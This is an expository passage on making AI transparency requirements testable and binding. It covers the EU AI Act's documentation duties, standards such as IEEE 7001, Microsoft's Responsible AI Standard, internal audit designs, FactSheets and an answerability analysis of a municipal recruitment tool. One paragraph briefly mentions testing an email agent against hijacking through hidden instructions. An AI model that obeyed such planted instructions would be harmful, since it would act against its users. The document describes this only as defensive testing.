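Many products depend on a model from another company, such as a large language model that a software firm adapts for banks. The Act calls these general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also give separate information to "downstream providers", the firms that build the model into their own systems. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

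Annex XI lists what the documentation for the AI Office should contain, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers. Models with systemic risk need additional entries on evaluation results and adversarial testing. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which turns the two annexes into a *Model Documentation Form* that marks which entries are meant for each kind of reader. The table gives the main entries, grouped as in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD.

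| Group of fields | For downstream providers, without asking | For the AI Office and national authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of developer and model, release date | The same |
| Model properties | Outline of the architecture, types of input and output | The same, plus design specifications and the reasons for them |
| Distribution and licences | Channels and licence | The same |
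| Use | Intended and acceptable uses, suitable systems, means of integration | Largely the same |
| Training process | Nothing | Methods, main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type, origin and curation | The same, plus quantity, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computing resources | Nothing | Amount of computation and training time |
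| Energy consumption | Nothing | Energy for training and for running the model |

The form goes further than Article 13 because it specifies both what information developers must record and who it is for. An evaluator can see whether a field is blank, but a completed field shows only that the developer gave an answer. National authorities must request information from the form through the AI Office, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for that purpose.

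The code's transparency chapter says that downstream providers need a good understanding of the model, partly so that they can meet their own legal duties. The form's columns may not give them enough information. For example, a firm that builds loan software on someone else's model must describe in its Annex IV file how the training data was obtained and selected, but the form makes that information available only to the authorities.

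The firm will have to get the rest by contract. Under the amended Article 25, the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If one company turns another's ordinary product into a high-risk system, the Omnibus also requires the original developer to hand over adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted testing, unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody was to change the product in this way. Cautious developers will probably put that statement in their standard terms, so this second duty may rarely apply. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines.

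### Technical standards

EU product law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that work on these standards is behind schedule. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code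 doesn't bring the same presumption.

Until the others arrive, developers can use voluntary documents. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that someone might disclose about an AI system. It defines each element and relates it to the aims of different readers, so a bank and its supplier can at least agree on what an item in a contract means. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the explainability specification whose terms the first section used, matches explanation methods to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life. Both documents help a developer choose what to provide, but neither specifies how much is enough.

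*Artificial Intelligence – Part 1: Transparency* (2020), from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, is expressly a set of recommendations. It provides checklists for each phase of a project, with numbered questions for the producer and the customer, and recommends an audit log of who made each decision. The questions are less testable than they look. For example, one asks whether the system automatically provides "sufficient transparency in the form of inference traces", meaning a logged sequence of the system's reasoning. The specification does not define "sufficient", and such a trace is much easier to get from a set of rules than from a neural network.

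IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to setting a testable requirement. It has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 calls for information on how the system works, with example scenarios, and level 2 calls for interactive training material. Level 3 requires the system itself to explain its most recent activity briefly and immediately when the user asks. At level 4, the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation, and at level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

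A tester could check level 3 on the loan software by scoring 50 applications, pressing a "why?" button after each and recording whether an explanation appears within two seconds. The company would have to choose the two-second limit itself, because level 3 requires an explanation "immediately" without specifying a time. It would also need a separate test of whether the explanations are true, since an invented reason could appear just as quickly.

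Buyers can also use the scales. A bank could require level 3 for its loan officers and level 4 for investigators in its contract, and an auditor could later grade the software on the same scales. But the standard doesn't set a level that loan systems should reach, so a developer could accurately report level 1 and leave the bank to decide whether that is acceptable.

### How far the documents agree

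These documents don't fit together well, so a developer can't easily use one to fill the gaps in another. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a study by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues published by the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, compared seven texts from 2019 to 2024. These were the AI Act, the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary, the German specification VDE SPEC 90012, a guideline from the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, and IEEE 7000, an ethical design standard separate from IEEE 7001.

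The researchers drew up 24 criteria. One was whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. Three covered the stage of a system's life, eleven covered the kind of information (such as training data, limitations or business interests), and nine covered the audience. At least two researchers read each document and marked every criterion as met, not met or unclear. A larger group settled disagreements and marked a criterion as unclear if they could not fully agree.

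A comparison of seven documents found that "no two documents share a completely compatible conception" of transparency, and that definitions and requirements often remain vague. Three of the seven had no clear definition. All seven held that transparency should depend on the audience, but many did not clearly identify the audiences. Every document mentioned users, but fewer covered the people who have to check transparency. Only four explicitly named testing and auditing organisations, and only the AI Act and the VDE specification clearly addressed regulators. Only the AI Act dealt with models that pass from one company to another.

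According to Genovesi and colleagues, part of the cause is that most of the texts define transparency implicitly, through the measures they propose, instead of settling the concept first and deriving measures from it. Van de Poel calls settling the concept "conceptualisation", a step the texts seem to skip much as companies do.

The study was a pilot, and its choice of documents came from discussions on German standardisation. The ratings also required much interpretation, although if several specialists can't agree on what a requirement means, a developer is unlikely to do better. A more serious limitation is that the comparison left out ISO/IEC 12792 and the standards then being prepared for the AI Act, which may be clearer.

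### What a developer must still decide alone

The loan company could follow every text above and still have to write most of its acceptance criteria. For example, Article 13 requires it to tell the bank how accurate the software is and by what metric, but the company picks the metric. If 5 in 100 borrowers default, software that predicts everyone will repay is right 95 per cent of the time but useless to a lender. The company could still put "95 per cent accurate" in the instructions. Annex IV requires it to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but that explanation goes in the technical file, which the bank has no right to read.

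Article 13's opening requirement also needs a numerical threshold. The company might give 30 loan officers the instructions and ten scored applications each, then count how often they interpret the score correctly. Neither the Act nor the LIST and RISE mapping specifies whether 70 per cent correct would be "sufficiently transparent" or whether the threshold should be 95 per cent.

Article 86 also leaves open what the applicant's explanation must contain. It entitles her to one that is "clear and meaningful", and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) shows how an accurate explanation could fall short of that. In its example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She earns an extra $5,000 a year, saves it, and reapplies at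 34 with $14,000. If the bank uses a complex model, it may refuse her again, because the advice held only for her earlier age and income, and both have changed.

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider add a card stating which changes leave the advice valid and which may invalidate it. They argue that such cards could help put parts of the AI Act into practice. That is plausible, but the Act doesn't mention them, so the company and the bank have to decide whether to give the applicant only the advice or also its limits.

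Annex IV at least requires the developer to document its key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made among the technical solutions it adopted to comply. If the developer accepts that only 70 per cent of loan officers will understand the score because a clearer display would cost too much, it should record that reason in the file, where an authority can read and dispute it.

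## How do companies make the requirements binding on their own teams?

A regulator can fine a company for a gap in its technical file, but whether the gap gets filled depends on engineers with a release date to meet. Companies therefore need internal rules that a team can't quietly skip. Two interview studies conducted before ChatGPT's release suggest why encouragement alone isn't enough.

### What developers did when nobody required it

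Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, reported eight interviews from three Finnish projects building healthcare prototypes: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a diagnostic tool based on speech recognition, and an indoor navigation tool. Only the statistical tool's team tried to make its algorithms and data transparent, because that project formally required it. The diagnostic tool's developers agreed that transparency could be important but didn't pursue it, and both they and the navigation team used other companies' components as black boxes.

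The formal requirement may not have been the only cause. The statistical team also had the strongest mathematical knowledge and chose algorithms it understood in depth, and three projects are too few to separate the two explanations. But the developers took responsibility for secure data and error-free code, where they had established practices to follow. They could also imagine their systems harming people, but had no method for acting on that concern. Prégent and Grinbaum noticed much the same gap in the training sessions they described in 2026, so it probably persists even though the technology has changed since 2019.

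Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) found a different problem in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. The scientists and engineers they interviewed often used "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably and meant only explainability. The 21 interviewees worked at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and were asked between February and April 2021 about the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. The government lists "transparency and explainability" as one principle but gives the two words distinct meanings, and transparency includes letting people know when an AI system significantly affects them. The principle came up in 18 interviews, behind only reliability and safety (19). One interviewee described choosing a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain. When interviewees did discuss transparency separately, they often meant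 open science, such as publishing code so that others could reproduce a result.

A team that reads the principle this way could build a tool that gives reasons for every loan refusal, yet never tell applicants that software scored them. The interviewees all worked for one research agency and had volunteered or been suggested by colleagues, so the study can't show how common the misreading is in companies. Still, whoever writes a company's rules can easily avoid it by writing separate requirements for disclosure and explanation.

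### Microsoft's three transparency goals

Microsoft made its requirements binding on product teams through its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules. It released the second version publicly in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). In a blog post that month, Microsoft (2022) explained that the Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, the steps a team must take, and matches tools to particular requirements. Version 2 has 17 goals, three of them for transparency.

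| Goal | Applies to | What the team must deliver | Release criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility for decisions | Systems whose outputs inform decisions by or about people | A design that helps decision-makers, and the people they decide about, to interpret the system's behaviour | Yes, with a plan if the system misses them |
| Communication to stakeholders | All AI systems | Published documentation on capabilities, intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy | None |
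| Disclosure of AI interaction | Systems that imitate human interaction, or that make or alter realistic images, audio or video | A design that informs people about the AI, and labels on content for use elsewhere | Yes, but no plan specified |

The communication goal has the weakest check. Teams must publish documentation so that customers "can understand the system", and must review it every year and whenever uses, functions or performance data change. But they don't have to find out whether customers understand the system.

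Intelligibility has the fullest set of requirements. If the loan-scoring company adopted them, its team would have to:

1. identify the people who use the scores (loan officers) and the people subject to the decisions (applicants);
2. design the software so that both groups can understand its intended uses, interpret its behaviour and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much;
3. define a method, with metrics or a scoring guide, for testing whether each group can interpret the results "reasonably well";
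4. set release criteria;
5. run the tests before release, record the results and decide how often to repeat them;
6. if the software misses a criterion, agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it, and document the plan.

The first step belongs in an impact assessment, which the team writes while defining the product. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must then update the assessment and have it reviewed at least annually, when adding an intended use, and before each new release stage.

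This is much closer to a testable requirement than the AI Act's "sufficiently transparent", because the team must choose a measure and a pass mark. But the goal doesn't require the reviewers to approve the pass mark, so a team that expects only 70 per cent of loan officers to interpret the score correctly can set it at 70 per cent. The goal does cover applicants as well as loan officers, whereas the instructions for use under Article 13 are written for the bank.

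### Owners, gates, exceptions and records

A requirement has little force unless somebody is accountable for it. The six steps are assigned only to the team and its reviewers, not to a named person, but the loan-refusal chain had one named owner for the notice's wording and another for sending it. If a step has no named owner, each member of a busy team can reasonably assume that a colleague has done it.

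A release gate is a point that a product can't pass without approval. It gives reviewers leverage while changes are still possible. The Standard's approval step comes before development, early enough to stop a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it.

Any company with gates also needs an exception process for products that miss a criterion. Suppose the loan team set its pass mark at 85 per cent and the officers interpreted only 74 per cent of the scores correctly. Under the sixth step, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan. The step doesn't require the release to wait, specify who may refuse it, or set a deadline for closing the gap. Version 2 is stricter about reliability. If a system can't meet the reliability criteria, the team must reassess the system's intended uses and update its documentation.

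A release gate that allows exceptions has some merit. If missing a criterion always stopped a release, teams would have a strong reason to set criteria they were sure to meet. A documented exception at least keeps the shortfall visible, but it needs an expiry date and a named person who accepted the risk. Otherwise, the temporary plan may become permanent.

The record of a decision should contain the test result, the criterion, the decision, the reasons and the name of the person who decided, so that someone else can judge the decision later. To support such documentation, Microsoft launched an internal workflow tool that gathers the Standard's requirements in one place, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

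### What replaced version 2

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on newer risks in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. It has a Developer Chapter for the models, platforms and applications Microsoft builds, and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' applications that Microsoft uses or offers to the public. Core requirements always apply, and scenario requirements add rules for particular cases, such as AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Microsoft can therefore update the rules for agents without rewriting the rest.

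The Deployer Chapter is useful for a company in the bank's position. Teams must examine the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own use, and record the remaining risk and why they went ahead. They also list the application's intended uses and known limitations in an internal register.

Microsoft's description of the new Standard covers its structure but not each requirement, so an outsider can't tell from it whether teams still choose their own pass marks or what happens when they miss them. The superseded version 2 is more informative on those points.

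Microsoft does say more about who oversees the programme. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets quarterly for this purpose. Corporate vice presidents from across the business sit on the council, and "champions" inside the product groups help teams with daily implementation.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. More than 450 cases went to a separate review of "sensitive uses", which include any system with a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. Loan scoring would probably qualify. These figures don't show how often reviewers refused, delayed or changed a release.

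Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, went through a sensitive-use review. Its team tested it against attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions, made it ask for approval before sending anything the user hadn't already authorised, and released it to a limited programme in March 2026 before general release in June. Microsoft reports that the agent was more resistant to such attacks, but gives no scores or pass marks. Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, has a stricter release rule. Its teams run automated tests of safety and of whether answers match their sources, and halt deployment if the results miss the quality bar.

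### An audit from inside the company

Reviewers at a gate judge one product at a time, usually on what its team has told them. An internal auditor can check whether the team followed the rules and whether the rules served their purpose. The text of version 2 doesn't include an internal audit, although Microsoft may audit its teams under other policies. Some Microsoft products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, are certified against ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, according to the company's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026).

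*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, presents the best-known design for an internal AI audit. They called it SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and likely effects, and confirm which principles apply | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
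| Mapping | Find out who built which part, and interview them | Map of the people involved, system overview, interview findings |
| Artefact collection | Check that the product team's documents exist | Audit checklist, with the team's model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways they have predicted | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Updated risk analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report |

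A failure modes and effects analysis, which aerospace engineers have long used, links the later stages. During mapping, the auditors begin a list of the ways the system could foreseeably fail. They use the list to choose their tests and update it with the results. For the loan software, one entry might be that the notice names an input that barely affected the score. The auditors would rate how serious that failure is for an applicant, estimate from tests how often it happens, and rank it against the other failures.

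The interviews can reveal problems that no single team would find. Raji and colleagues point out that decisions that are each right in their own context can still cause trouble in combination. The bank's letter template, which has room for only one of the developer's three reasons, is an example.

The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to document each stage of development. For an AI system, it would collect the documents from the whole process so that someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. The summary report condenses this file.

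The framework also recommends asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk rather than asking yes-or-no questions, because people tick checklist boxes without thinking. As noted in the first section, ForHumanity wants audit rules to have yes-or-no answers. An auditor can do both by using open questions to find out what happened and a yes-or-no criterion to decide whether it was good enough.

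The framework offers least on that second step. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a technical team will want to know the threshold for acceptable performance, but suggest only that people could develop such thresholds for ethics, as safety engineers have for physical risk. Their examples are also hypothetical. In them, a consultancy audits a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. It could approve the smile detector once it had been retrained on more varied faces and customers could opt in, but might stall or cancel the screening tool. The examples show how the stages fit together, but not whether real managers would cancel a profitable project on an auditor's advice.

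Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that companies rarely show to outsiders. But they work for the same company as the people they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that the audits could become reputation management.

### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

One protection is to have auditors report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. This is standard in banks and listed companies, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for developers of the most advanced models. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan for the board to approve. The proposal is partly a response to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic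 risks, but doesn't specify what form that assurance should take.

The audits would cover three levels: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the governance that decides on its release. Auditing governance is the cheapest, but it can miss what is happening in the model and the systems around it. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known security holes unpatched until attackers used them.

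They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. Audits would take place every year, and more often for the fastest-changing risks, with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take safety staff away from their own work.

What the auditors may see determines how much they can conclude. Gomez and colleagues adopt four categories of information. Suppose a company claims that it never releases a model without the safety team's approval:

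- **Structural information**, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, would show that the rule exists and who is responsible for it.
- **Procedural information**, such as system documentation and evaluation methods, would show how the approval is meant to work.
- **Operational information**, such as interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, would show whether staff follow the procedure under pressure.
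- **Technical information**, such as test results, logs, code and model weights, would show what the safety team had tested and when.

An auditor who has only the first two can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. Technical information is also the most dangerous to share, because someone who stole the weights could misuse the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with controlled rooms, tiered permissions and time limits. They say that if the company still refuses access, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

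The proposal is based on auditing standards and experience in other industries rather than a trial at an AI company. It focuses on catastrophic risk, but its governance audits would also cover the integrity of what a company discloses to outsiders. An auditor could trace a published accuracy figure to the original test results. Without access to those results, the auditor could confirm only that the company has a procedure for checking its figures.

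## How is it established who needs to know what?

An auditor with access to every log and test result still has to decide what to look for. Developers tend to choose what to disclose from the material they already have. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a Mozilla Foundation report, draws on surveys and interviews with 59 people who build AI systems and have experience with transparency. These builders focused on accuracy and debugging, and the information they provided differed noticeably from what they considered useful. Only 19 of the 52 survey respondents completed the questionnaire, so the findings are rough, but they suggest that a company's disclosures are a poor guide even to what its own staff think readers need.

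The alternative is to start with the reader and list the questions she must be able to answer. A question is easier to check than a topic. A developer can cover "training data" in one sentence or a hundred pages, but it is easy to check whether a file contains the answer to "Did the training data include self-employed borrowers?"

People's questions come from their rights, duties and tasks. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) adopts legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that the right behind a disclosure determines what the disclosure must contain. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see them, while someone with a right not to suffer discrimination has to see which factors the decision-maker used. The table applies this to the loan software using example questions.

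| Role | Source of the need | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Right to contest the decision | Which facts about me lowered the score, and is any of them wrong? |
| Loan officer | Task of deciding a borderline application | Is the score less reliable for an applicant like this one? |
| Complaints handler at the bank | Duty to review a disputed refusal | Which version scored her, on what inputs, and did anyone override it? |
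| Auditor | Duty to report on the developer's claims | Does the software work as well for self-employed applicants as the developer says? |

A description of the training data might help the auditor, whose questions depend partly on what the developer has claimed, but it would hardly help the complaints handler.

A general scale of transparency can't make these distinctions. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) showed designers the transparency levels for users from a late draft of IEEE 7001. The designers thought transparency was important and wanted help with it, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. A loan officer with one borderline case a day would probably find the continuous explanation required at level 5 more annoying than useful.

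### FactSheets: interviewing the readers first

Researchers at IBM built a documentation method around readers' needs. A FactSheet is a collection of facts about how people developed, tested and deployed an AI model or service, and its contents vary with the audience. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, described seven steps, which they had worked out while documenting nearly two dozen models. Their running example has a reader called Carmen, who checks models before release, and a data scientist called Priya, who builds them. A small team runs the process:

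1. The team asks Carmen what decisions she makes, what she needs to know for each, and how familiar she is with data science and the subject area.
2. It asks Priya what she knows about the model that nobody else does, and works out which facts software could record automatically.
3. It writes a template, which is a list of questions that every FactSheet of this kind must answer.
4. It fills in the template itself, to catch obvious problems before taking up other people's time.
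5. Priya and the other people who hold the facts complete it for a real model.
6. Carmen imagines doing her job with the result. She identifies what is missing, superfluous or confusing, and ranks the items by importance.
7. The team repeats the process for other readers.

Richards and colleagues say that half an hour with one person in each role is enough to begin. They also show how much two templates for the same model can differ. IBM's catalogue included a model that recognises 80 kinds of object in photographs. A programmer browsing the catalogue wants to know what goes into the model, what comes out, and when it performs poorly. Suppose she builds it into a service that lets residents send their city photos of graffiti or broken glass, and the city's ethics board has to approve the service. The board needs to know whether anyone could trace a photo to the phone's owner, and whether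 the model misses damage in crowded streets, which could lead the city to send more repair crews to richer neighbourhoods.

Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare AI team that used the method on four models over three months, and interviewed 16 people. One data scientist skipped the first step to save time and adapted an example from IBM's website. The team then realised that much of the content was wrong for its readers, and rewrote a good deal of it. In five of the seven interviews with FactSheet producers, interviewees said the method had revealed documentation needs they hadn't known about. They had each spent 6 to 24 hours on the work.

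Nine of the ten readers preferred the result to their earlier documentation. They still found gaps, which mostly depended on their jobs. A regulatory specialist wanted the known risks and what the team had done about them, a researcher wanted to know how the team had cleaned the data, and a product manager wanted to know who was already using the model.

This is encouraging, but all three evaluators had helped design the method, and the team had finished only two of the four FactSheets. None of the 16 people was a patient. Richards and colleagues suggest consulting regulators and members of the public in the seventh step, which a team short of time may never reach.

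### Question-driven design

A FactSheet describes a model or service as a whole, while a doctor looking at a risk score wants an explanation on the screen. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, proposed a way to decide which explanations a product should offer. It builds on *Questioning the AI* (2020), in which Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 design practitioners and assembled a bank of typical questions that users ask about AI. The process has four steps:

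1. Designers define the task with users, then ask what they would want to ask the system, why they would ask it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. The designers sort the questions into categories and choose priorities. They summarise users' reasons separately as requirements, because two people may ask the same question for different reasons.
3. Designers and engineers choose a technique for each category. A "why" question may call for a method that estimates each input's contribution, and a question about changing the result for a counterfactual method, while a question about training data may need only a short document.
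4. The team builds a design, tests it against the requirements and revises it.

Liao and colleagues tried the process on software that predicts a patient's risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. None of the performance questions mentioned a standard accuracy metric. Participants wanted to know, for example, which patients the system might get wrong, and a developer who published only an overall accuracy figure would not have answered that question.

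The participants' reasons for asking mattered as much as their questions. To show how to reduce a patient's risk, the first design listed the factors whose removal would lower the predicted risk most. This answered the question, but some of the factors, such as past emergency visits, were ones no doctor can remove. The design therefore failed a requirement that the system help users choose the most practical next step. The engineers then barred the software from suggesting unchangeable factors, and the team linked the remaining ones to resources such as vaccination or help with quitting smoking.

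The case demonstrates the process but does not test it, because Liao and colleagues did not compare it with any other process and kept the final system confidential. Several explainability researchers also worked on the project, so an ordinary product team might find the third step harder.

### Transparency as answerability

Interviews have two weaknesses as a source of questions. People can ask only about what they know exists, so a loan applicant who has never heard of the scoring software won't ask how it works. A well-chosen question may also be impossible to answer because nobody kept the information.

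Brännström and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden address both problems by defining transparency as a relation between a system and a role. A system is transparent to a role if people in that role have enough access to answer their legitimate questions, meaning those that follow from their rights, duties and responsibilities. A question can therefore be legitimate even if nobody has thought to ask it.

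To find out whether a question has an answer, analysts draw the decision process as a network. A site is a place that holds information, such as a CV or a score. A channel is a step that turns information at some sites into information at others, such as an interview or a meeting. Information flows only from inputs to outcomes, and an analyst can expand any channel into smaller steps to add detail. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) describes how such a network was drawn in an earlier recruitment case. Two interviewers sketched the flow independently while talking to two recruiters and a developer, then merged their sketches and checked each channel for missing inputs.

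A question is a set of alternatives, each covering some of the ways the process could be. Let *P* be the set of all detailed networks that fit what is known about the system, and let *A*₁, *A*₂, … be the alternatives. The description settles the question when *P* ⊆ *A*ᵢ for exactly one *i*, meaning that every network in *P* falls under that alternative and no other alternative contains them all. If the description rules out some alternatives but leaves several open, it partly answers the question. If it rules out all of them, the question rests on a false assumption.

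Three questions about an AI recruitment tool show the difference:

- Does the tool use the CV in scoring? The alternatives are that a path leads from the CV to the score, or that none does. The tool's design contains no such path, so the answer is no.
- Does software do the scoring? The design allows four kinds of scoring, three by software and one by a person. It doesn't settle which one a given candidate received, so someone has to look at that candidate's record.
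- How does the tool score free-text answers? The description names this step but shows nothing inside it, so there is no answer at this level of detail.

The same test applies to each role, using only the information available to people in that role. They may know how the process works, have access to records of particular cases, or both. The test is deliberately strict when that information is incomplete. If a reviewer can see six scores that fed into a decision but knows that a hidden seventh factor may have overridden them, she can't conclude that the six explain the result.

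### A municipality assesses a recruitment tool

The tool in these examples is a real commercial product that a municipality was considering adopting when the assessment took place. The assessors conducted more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the vendor, and read the municipality's policies and the vendor's compliance documents. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, although the firm received nothing for the research.

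For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every CV on a four-point scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. After tests, interviews and reference checks, the hiring manager made the final choice. Nobody had to document the reasons for a score, and nobody formally recorded the grounds for the shortlist.

The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The municipality could use it only to collect applications and filter out people who lack a mandatory qualification. The municipality could also let the tool's ranking replace the two human scores while keeping the meeting, or drop the meeting and interview only the top-ranked candidates. The table shows some of the answers Brännström and colleagues found for each arrangement. "Through others" means the person has to rely on someone else's access.

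| Role and question | No tool | Tool filters | Tool ranks, people shortlist | Tool shortlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: At which step did I drop out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my result? | Through others | Through others | Partly, through others | Partly, through others |
| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly for the top group, no for the rest |
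| Appeals assessor: On what grounds did they decide? | Through others | Through others | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: Do the records show that they followed the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Suppose a rejected candidate appeals, saying that the shortlisting meeting ignored the published criteria. The appeals assessor can ask the recruiter and the hiring manager what they considered, and they may answer honestly. But she needs a record to check whether they followed the procedure. The file contains only two scores and perhaps some personal notes, which don't show whether they did.

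The vendor can't help her, because even if it published its source code, training data and every test result, she still wouldn't know what two people said in a meeting room. When the tool does the ranking, her answer improves to "partly", presumably because the software keeps its scores, but the scores don't show why the people in the meeting followed or overrode the ranking. To remedy this, the municipality started logging informal decisions after the assessment.

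The vendor used human evaluators to score a minority of candidates, but its output didn't show which ones. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by someone who gave two hostile answers early in the chat and many competent ones afterwards, yet received low scores throughout. The software scores each answer separately, so low scores for the later answers would suggest a fault if it gave them. A human evaluator takes earlier answers into account and may have marked the later ones down because of the hostility. The assessor can't tell which happened without knowing who did the scoring. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored.

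### The framing trap

A vendor's test results for one component can also mislead a reader who takes them to describe the whole process. For example, the reader might assume that a scoring model's measured accuracy or fairness also holds for the decisions people make with it. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this error the framing trap.

Suppose 200 people apply for a post, and a test has found that the tool's scoring model treats men and women equally. How much this finding matters depends on how the municipality uses the tool, even though the model and its test results stay the same. If the tool only filters applications, the finding has very little bearing on who gets the job, because people still assess everyone who has the mandatory qualifications. If the tool passes on a shortlist of the top 20, software alone rejects the other 180, and the finding matters a great deal. In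 the arrangement between these two, people at the meeting can overrule the ranking, but accepting it takes less effort.

The inputs also matter. If the chat interview is harder for people who aren't fluent in its language, they may give worse answers and be at a disadvantage even if the model scores every answer correctly. The tool's language setting partly addressed this. An assessor has to establish where the model is used in the process, what happens as a result of its output, how its inputs are produced, and which people they describe. A vendor can rarely answer all of this alone, because much of the information belongs to its customer.

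### Answerable does not mean understood

Brännström and colleagues leave comprehension out of their definition. They argue that an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well, and that a clear explanation is useless if it is untrue. They acknowledge that a recruiter who can open a candidate's full scores but can't interpret them doesn't have effective transparency. Likewise, a business analyst in the healthcare study could see the model's performance metrics in the FactSheet but didn't know which values were good or bad. Interviews and user tests are still the way to find such failures, so the network complements them rather than replacing them.

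The framework also can't determine which questions are legitimate. For the municipality, the researchers used the interviewees' professional responsibilities as a stand-in for their legal duties, and another analyst might have drawn up a different list. Access to an answer doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it, which matters for a recruiter who is supposed to oversee the tool.

These methods examine one system at a time. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) looked for wider patterns in generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026, and held a focus group with some of the end users. Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether a tool they used provided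 each one. For each feature, the researchers converted importance to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the feature was available.

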